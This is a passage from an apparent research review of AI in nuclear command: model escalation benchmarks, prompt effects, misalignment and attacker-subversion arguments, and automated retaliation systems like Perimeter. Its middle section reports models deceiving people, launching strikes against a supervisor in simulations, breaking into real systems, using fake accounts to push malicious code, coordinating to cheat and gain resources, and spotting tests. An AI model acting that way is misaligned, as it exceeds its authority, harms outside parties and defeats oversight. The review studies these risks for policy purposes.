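In a newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a course of action, with no opponent, score or winner. This is closer to what an adviser does. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the firms developing decision systems based on language models for the US government. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI rejects AI that makes nuclear decisions and favours AI that supports human judgement.

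Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country had to decide and added sentences that raised the pressure, which gave 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

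The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

A model's leanings are hard to guess from one kind of question. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. Claude gave some of the mildest advice in a crisis but rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. On average, the models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because some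 states do have a policy of threatening early nuclear use.

The models often answered the same prompt differently when asked again. A model's answer was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This is awkward in an adviser. Take a hypothetical question to which a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five:

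- Two officers who each ask it once will disagree about whether to make the threat 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).
- An officer who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation to make the threat (1 − 0.8⁵), and could pass on only that one.
- A leader who receives a single well-argued memo cannot tell whether the next run would have argued the opposite.

Human advisers also disagree, though Jensen and colleagues did not measure how much. A leader can hear two advisers argue, but won't see that a model's answers vary unless someone asks it the same question again.

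Staff could run each question many times and report the spread of answers. They could also lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness, and shuffled the order of the options on every run. A lower temperature would probably give steadier answers, but it could also make a nearly undecided model look firm. Steadier answers are also not necessarily more restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

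### Can better instructions fix it?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) attribute much of the problem to careless use. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and measured how far each simulated country escalated. When they told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before choosing an action, the average score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The same instruction eliminated nuclear strikes, of which there had been about six across ten runs of the simulation. Asking the model to weigh its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary cut the score by 28%, and lowering the temperature almost to zero cut it by 48%.

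Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The effect is large for a change of fewer than 50 words that anyone can make. But the experiment covers one small model in one scenario, with ten runs per change. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so an instruction that made the model give in to everything would have scored as well as one that made it prudent.

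Other experiments have found that instructions can make models less restrained. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without a list of the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and the two newer models less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Perhaps the models gave most weight to protecting American lives.

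*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version the state was already winning, so a launch was pointless, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40% of runs. The rate rose to 93% when an instruction to do all its reasoning in English was added, and was 37% when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

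The language of the reasoning matters more than anyone writing a staff manual would expect. Instructions clearly can restrain a model, but finding out which ones do requires testing the exact model and wording that an adviser will use. The restraint also lasts only as long as the people in charge keep the instruction, and staff under pressure to find a way to win might well drop it.

### From the games to real advice

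GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Two nuclear-armed rivals | Tactical strikes in 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Two nuclear-armed rivals, often with more at stake | Tactical strikes in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Varied crises with five options | Under 2% of answers |
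| Touchent | A launch wins at once and carries no risk | 93% to 100% of answers |

A share of games tends to be higher than a share of answers, but that cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, most of which came from the difference in situation. So none of these numbers can be taken as the rate at which the model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data about models and reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a war between human leaders. It is a weaker objection to using them to study AI advisers, because a government would need to know what a model tends to recommend before using it as an adviser.

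Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn to reason like the texts they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and little has been written on how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since models that probably learned from many of the same texts differ almost threefold in the benchmark. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game with AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states and argue that the cause is still unknown. The cause matters because developers could use further training to correct a habit learned from texts, whereas an effect of the game's rules might never appear in a real headquarters.

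Fixed lists of options also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they then proposed cooperating under certain conditions, so the main results make the models look more hostile to arms control than they are. The extra choice made less difference in the escalation scenarios. Across all the topics, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included anything nuclear.

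Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared models with human players. Lamparth and colleagues did, but their game had no nuclear options. It is therefore unclear whether models are more likely than officials to threaten or use nuclear weapons. For example, experts given the benchmark's scenarios might recommend a nuclear threat in 5% of cases or in 30%.

The models may also have treated the crises as games. Touchent chose the board-game framing because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. An officer who asked directly might get the same refusal, or might learn to rephrase the question. However, Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated.

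Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. The newer models may not behave the same way, and they may not be safer. Payne wants researchers to track how behaviour changes from one generation to the next, which is easier now that Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts. A military would also have to test its own version, because its documents, tools and standing instructions could change the answers. Even then, according to Fujimoto and Benz, no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

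### Advice and the final decision

The benchmark reveals another gap in promises that only people will decide on nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear threat in up to 22% of escalation answers. A norm about the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover threats, even though a threat can start the exchange that ends in a launch. Nor does it cover the conventional strikes and alerts that come earlier in a crisis and can also lead to a launch.

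Advice can also narrow a leader's choices. If staff asked a model that behaved like Payne's players for three ways out of a crisis, none of the three might include a concession, and the leader would choose freely from a list without one. The benchmark is a reason not to overstate this risk, since its models quite often recommended no escalation when that was an option. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more worried about the leader's own thinking. They argue that today's AI can amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

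The importance of these findings depends on whether leaders would follow the advice, which the studies did not test. Automation bias suggests that some would. But a president advised to threaten nuclear war may also reject the advice outright, and has human advisers who can object. *Play to prevent* (2025), a European Leadership Network commentary on AI and nuclear risk, proposes experimental wargames on AI decision support as a remedy. Wargames have changed policy before. Proud Prophet, a US wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

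One useful experiment would give the same crisis to many teams of officials, some with no AI adviser, some with a cautious one and some with an aggressive one. If the teams made similar choices regardless, a norm that protects only the final decision would protect most of what matters, but if their choices shifted towards their adviser's recommendations, the norm would have to cover the advice as well.

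## AI systems that act against their operators or are turned by an attacker

People can lose control because an AI system works against them, not only because it does its job badly, as when a warning system mistakes sunlight for missiles or an adviser recommends threats too readily. The system may be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers and operators did not intend, or an outsider may have subverted it. Tests are less likely to expose this than an ordinary fault, because such a system may behave perfectly until a critical moment.

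### What losing control means

Most definitions of loss of control describe a failure to restrain an AI system. Somani and colleagues (2025), for example, define it as situations where human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey such definitions and object that they often leave control itself undefined. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably.

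On this account, people need four things to be in control. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must also have goals that fit their own.

A false alarm can give nuclear commanders wrong information, and a one-sided adviser can distort their decisions. A misaligned or subverted AI system has goals that conflict with those of the people it serves, and it may cause either of these failures in pursuing them.

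People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If an AI agent that repairs military networks accidentally blocked every order, neither people nor the agent would command the missiles. Stix and colleagues (2025) would rate a loss of control by its severity and how long it lasts. An unwanted launch is extreme on both counts, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

### The argument from misaligned AI

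The argument for withholding weapons from AI has three premises:

- A future AI system may be misaligned.
- Access to weapons would greatly increase the harm such a system could do or threaten.
- Withholding links between AI and weapons would reduce its access.

If all three claims are true, states have a reason not to link AI to these weapons. An AI system whose task is to keep a nuclear force ready to retaliate might treat an order to stand down as an obstacle, even if it had no hatred or desire for power.

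### The record of misaligned behaviour

Researchers disagree about how likely future systems are to be misaligned. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI far beyond human ability is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most existing language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026.

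Xu and colleagues (2025), whose work Fujimoto and Benz review, provided some early evidence by testing 12 models in simulations. The models could deceive people without being told to and could launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. Assessments of real use were less alarming. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".

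METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against security measures, but METR expected that within months such deployments would become much harder to stop.

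That summer, AI companies and testers disclosed incidents on real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

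The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test, without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In a comparable incident at OpenAI, an agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm. OpenAI then slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026).

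Capable models therefore do sometimes act against their operators' wishes outside a simulation. It is less clear why. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents with its models to weak operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, describes more organised behaviour at OpenAI, with swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Even Anthropic's milder explanation is worrying for military use, because military tasks often involve harming an opponent, and a system that goes too far in pursuit of one could start a war.

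In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of these incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The UK institute found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but it and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

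In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

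If the risk is low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, it could rise with each new model. This matters for nuclear command, where equipment stays in service for decades. A military that approved a link based on a 2026 model would probably want to use the same link for that model's successors.

No one can yet reliably quantify the chance of misalignment. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

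A model that behaves well nearly all the time could still be dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) estimates a roughly 90% chance that current AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, RohanS puts the chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at about 80%, but thinks misbehaviour on the remaining inputs would still create more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies in the same post that most of the danger comes from systems with consistently wrong goals. Even if Cotton-Barratt is right about AI in general, RohanS's concern applies to nuclear command, because nuclear crises are so rare that years of good behaviour in routine work would reveal little about how a model would behave in one.

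### What access to weapons would add

How much danger a link to weapons adds depends on how capable the AI system is. A weak model can do little harm by itself but could kill millions of people if it had authority to launch nuclear weapons, so nearly all of the danger comes from the link. An AI far beyond human ability might not need a link to do such harm. For example, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the fear that AI could help to invent new biological weapons. The link therefore matters most for systems that could exploit it but would struggle to do comparable damage without it, which probably include current models.

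An AI system with access to nuclear weapons could also gain leverage without launching them, because people might not dare to shut down a system that could credibly threaten a launch. A far-sighted system would have a reason not to launch, since a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories on which AI depends. But it could still make threats, and a system fixed on a narrow task might not take its own survival into account.

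Even without the authority to launch, a misaligned system could cause a launch by falsely reporting an attack to a leader who had no other source of warning.

### Ways around a missing link

The most serious doubt about refusing to link AI to weapons is that a capable AI could get around the restriction. It could persuade or deceive someone who has access, break into the systems that control weapons, or do harm without weapons. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems and put pressure on a real person, so this concern is more than theoretical. AI's hacking skills are also improving. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

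Supporters of the norm can reply that extra barriers delay a harmful action and give people more chances to notice it. A system with a direct link to a weapon might need to take only one wrong action, while one without a link has to complete a longer and more suspicious series of steps. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable, which for now protects people against a sudden takeover. Extra steps would strengthen that protection, although Skorburg does not expect the gap between capability and reliability to last forever.

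Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a system has a 0.05 chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned system has a 0.5 chance of gaining access to weapons, and that with access it has a 0.2 chance of using them. The overall risk is:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005

That risk is 1 in 200, or 0.005. It falls to 0.002 if withholding links cuts the chance of access to 0.2, but only to 0.004 if other routes keep the chance of access at 0.4.

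Vigilant staff could recover much of the lost benefit. Suppose the system must take three unauthorised steps to get around the missing link, and staff have a 20% chance of stopping it at each step. It would complete all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the 0.4 is its chance of gaining access with nobody watching, staff would cut that chance to about 0.2 and the overall risk to about 0.002.

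Developers do not always notice such incidents quickly, however. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. The incidents happened because the models had internet access in tests that were meant to run without it. A military could similarly believe that an AI system has no link to a weapons network when it does, so a promise to withhold such links is worth little unless someone checks that they are absent.

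People who disagree about how likely misalignment is can still agree on what share of the risk withholding links would remove. If the chance of misalignment were 0.5 instead of 0.05, every result would be ten times as high, but withholding links would still remove 60% of the risk in the favourable case and 20% in the unfavourable one. That share depends on how many other routes are open, and more may open as AI becomes more capable.

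Whether to withhold a link also depends on its benefits. In the example, the links add between 0.001 and 0.003 to the risk. A link that lowered the chance of accidental nuclear war by more than that over the same period would make the state safer overall. Software that detects faulty sensors might do so, especially if it cannot send anything to the launch network. Such a benefit is much harder to imagine from software that can transmit launch orders. The argument from misalignment is therefore much stronger against links that give AI the power to act on weapons than against AI in general.

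### When an attacker turns the system

An attacker could turn even a well-aligned system against its operators, so this danger exists whether or not AI systems are misaligned. The attacker could corrupt a model's training data, feed the model false information while it is running, or tamper with its software. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced models. They add that AI could help an adversary threaten command and control. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces and new pathways to nuclear use among the risks of commercial innovation.

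A planted flaw is harder to find in an AI model than in conventional software, because engineers can inspect code for unwanted changes but people generally cannot read what a model has learned. Military models may also depend on work done outside the military. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies and will probably use their models to extend existing military tools. An attacker might then target the AI company, its data or the outside software it uses. The attacker could also be another AI system, as when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code approved.

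A rival state would rarely want to trigger a launch against itself. It would have more reason to blind the warning system or delay orders so that its victim could not retaliate. A terrorist group or a third country might use false information to provoke a war between two other states.

Tampering can raise the risk of war even if it does not affect any weapon. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. A state that does suspect tampering may feel pressure to use its weapons while it still trusts them.

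### Forces that do not need soldiers' consent

Control is relative, as Chin and colleagues point out, so automated forces could obey their operator perfectly and still leave everyone else without control. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or desert. A small group with enough autonomous weapons might be able to rule without their consent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing everyone.

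Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent a dictator from turning AI weapons on the population, since the dictator can be the human who authorises every strike. Preventing that would require rules on who else must agree to an order. Most of the concern is about conventional weapons, because a regime would police its population with drones and ground robots, not nuclear missiles. But a nuclear arsenal could deter other countries from intervening. In nuclear command, the people who relay and check an order can also refuse to pass it on. Replacing them with software would remove that safeguard even if the software never made a mistake.

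The fear that a ruler could use military AI to seize power is in some tension with the argument about misalignment. To guard against this, developers could train the AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, as a soldier should. But a system that can refuse orders can also refuse a legitimate order to stand down, and someone would have to decide which refusals were faults. No ruler is known to have held power mainly through automated forces, so the fear rests only on argument so far.

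### Why military experts worry more about ordinary failure

Many people with military experience are more worried about ordinary failure than about AI that turns on its operators. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan argues that the most consequential risks to nuclear operations may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI direct authority over weapons. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that senior military officials from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China raised a similar concern at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore. They warned that AI is shortening the time for battlefield decisions so much that people cannot evaluate a situation fast enough to act rationally.

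The nuclear record supports this view. Faulty machines have caused nuclear alarms, while no publicly known alarm came from an AI system working against its operators. But the two kinds of failure can overlap. Anthropic's incidents began with an ordinary configuration error and became serious because the models were willing to break into systems. An agent in a military network could fail the same way.

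Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no model or simulation can capture the complexity of US nuclear command during a real crisis, and that there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle. This argument applies to both malfunctions and misalignment, and some precautions guard against both, such as keeping warning software physically separate from launch authority.

Backup systems protect well against unrelated faults, but two copies of one misaligned or subverted model might fail together in a crisis. A backup that uses a different model is safer.

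## The case for automation: credible retaliation and fear of falling behind

A government that knows these dangers might still link AI to its nuclear weapons to ensure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, to make its threats more believable, or to keep up with a rival. The first motive has the longest history. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system to ensure that it could retaliate.

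### How Perimeter worked

Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation of retaliation. An attacker might hope to escape it by killing the enemy's leaders and cutting their communications before they could give an order, even if many of the enemy's missiles survived. Strategists call this a decapitating strike. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Accounts of it disagree on an important point, but the broad sequence is fairly clear:

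1. In a crisis, the high command switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, tremors in the ground and a jump in air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it can, it goes no further.
4. If it cannot, the authority to launch passes to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command missiles take off and fly over the country's missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order directly to the weapons below.

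The account of the middle steps comes from the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people familiar with the system and explained it in a radio conversation published by KPBS (2009). Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in the bunker. The system did not require AI in today's sense.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. US intelligence tracked the test but at first saw nothing unusual in it. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which allowed the station to act by itself. The station ordered a command missile to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. Once in space, that missile relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40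 minutes after the command missile and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

Blair and Podvig disagree about step four. Blair, who had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, wrote that the small team at the radio station carried out only "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Podvig thinks someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide, though how much freedom the operators had is unknown. A Soviet document quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) supports his view. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary when it switched such a system on. The complaint would make little sense if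 Perimeter, which the military had tested the year before, already worked that way. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that Soviet nuclear command never operated in a fully automatic mode.

According to Podvig, people still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to launch. When deciding whether to launch, the officers in the bunker would have known little more than that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost contact with Moscow. Both facts are much harder to get wrong than a dot on a radar screen, though, and a false alarm from the satellites could not have produced either. But an accidental explosion on Soviet territory that coincided with a breakdown in communications might have looked the same as a decapitating strike, and the system would have been switched on when such accidents were most likely. Blair thought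 the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

### Could a Dead Hand make leaders more patient?

The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which is odd if its purpose was to deter an attack. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when the system entered service, did not know about it. Thompson offers three explanations. The Soviet military was secretive even towards its own arms negotiators, and an enemy who knew about the system could try to disable or trick it. Thompson also argues that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they were sure that retaliation would follow anyway, they could wait to see whether anything exploded instead of launching on what might be a false alarm. Thompson thinks the system made the world safer overall.

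This is the best argument for automated retaliation, because on this view a little automation at the end of the chain protects human judgement at the beginning. It also fits what Podvig reports about Soviet planning. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended that the country absorb an attack before answering it. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Such a plan works only if an order can reach the surviving launchers, and Perimeter was one of the systems that would carry it.

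There is no direct evidence, however, that any Soviet leader felt calmer because of Perimeter. Long before the system existed, the leadership had already chosen to wait, so the restraint came mainly from the plan and the number of missiles. The argument also supports only a system that acts after nuclear weapons have exploded, not one that launches on warning.

A state can also secure retaliation by spreading authority among more people. According to Thompson, the United States kept a command centre in the air throughout the Cold War and told the Soviet Union about it. Blair adds that US commanders had the authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are much the same conditions as Perimeter's. This arrangement leaves the judgement with people, though an officer with such authority might use it wrongly.

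### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States may need its own automated system because the time for a decision, already short with ballistic missiles, is shrinking further. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach Washington, or the centres that relay the president's orders, before anyone detected them. If Russia or China came to believe that such an attack would prevent retaliation, deterrence would fail.

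Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed this up as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin say openly that their system would go further than Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

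Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces that are better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station fast missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had very little time to respond and became more willing to negotiate. All three have serious drawbacks, but Lowther and McGiffin do not insist on AI as the answer. They acknowledge that AI often fails and that a nuclear command system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns the board game Go by playing it over and over. They do insist that the current plans for new missiles and bombers do not solve the problem of having too little time to respond.

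O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the problem is not new. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they would know less about where it would land. The Poseidon underwater drone threatens ports and coastal cities, but would have trouble getting near Washington or the command centre in Nebraska. Russia developed these weapons to get past American missile defences, as President Vladimir Putin has said publicly. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten the capital, but they have done so for decades, and the United States has dealt with the threat by dispersing its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites.

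O'Brien's second objection is that the data may be false or missing. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, the sensors and communication lines are targets. Lowther and McGiffin's comparison with Go weakens their case here, because a Go player can always see where the pieces are. O'Brien admits that people would also struggle to understand what was happening with half their data missing, but there is no sign that a computer would do better. O'Brien does want AI to help sort intelligence and aid decisions.

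Both sides want retaliation to be certain, and O'Brien lists cheaper ways to ensure it: mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. The president could also give missile submarines a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for the captain to open if the government has been destroyed. Some of the country's missile submarines are always at sea, and they do not have to launch within minutes. The automated system would therefore have a fairly narrow purpose, which is to save the silo-based missiles and the communication network from a surprise attack. It would not save the people in the target cities, because retaliating does not stop warheads already in flight.

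Lowther and McGiffin's design would carry a serious risk that a Perimeter-like system avoids. A false alarm alone could cause a launch unless the AI rejected it, and nobody would have to make another decision first. Their argument is strongest for a country that, unlike the United States, has no submarines at sea, few missiles and a capital close to its enemy's launchers.

### Tying one's own hands

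Guaranteeing retaliation is a defensive aim, but a state could also automate its weapons to coerce other states. Threats to start a nuclear war are usually hard to make credible because, if the target can strike back, carrying them out would be close to suicide. The target may well assume the leader will back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, name the nuclear taboo as a second obstacle.

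In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling described a way around this. If two climbers are roped together on a cliff, one who threatens to jump unless the other gives in will not be believed, since both would die. But if that climber steps closer to the edge, the chance of a fatal slip rises for both, and the other may give in to end the danger. Similarly, in the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Giving up control in this way, which theorists call tying one's own hands, is an advantage provided the opponent sees it happen.

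An example with invented numbers shows how much automation might add to the credibility of a nuclear threat. Suppose a state values defending an ally at 10 and avoiding a nuclear strike on itself at 200. It should back down if it thinks defending the ally has more than a 5% chance (10 ÷ 200) of provoking a strike. If the enemy's leader would have to order the strike in person, the state might put the chance at 2% and defend the ally. If a machine would launch automatically, the state might put the chance at 50% and back down.

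Leaders can also commit themselves to retaliating by making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, putting forces on high alert or giving launch authority to officers in the field. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop*, a person still has to choose to launch in each case. An automated system would remove that choice, and it would not hold back because launching was irrational unless it had been programmed to.

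### What British citizens and MPs said

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia under Putin has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Every participant first read an ambiguous threat. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and said Russia's radars and satellites could detect their use, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

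Participants then read a second version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries immediately at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the non-automated form, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated form, Russian AI systems would launch as soon as the warning system detected the missiles or aircraft. Western intelligence agencies confirmed that the automated launch system was switched on.

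The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about half of whom read each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike and any effect harder to detect. In October 2024, the researchers showed that milder wording to 117 members of the UK Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order.

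Making the threat explicit had a clear effect in all three experiments. After an ambiguous threat, 35% of participants in the first experiment thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%. The effect on MPs was smaller. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat with Putin in control and 39.1% after the automated one.

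The results for automation itself, compared with an explicit threat that Putin would carry out in person, are less consistent:

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (0.6 points) |
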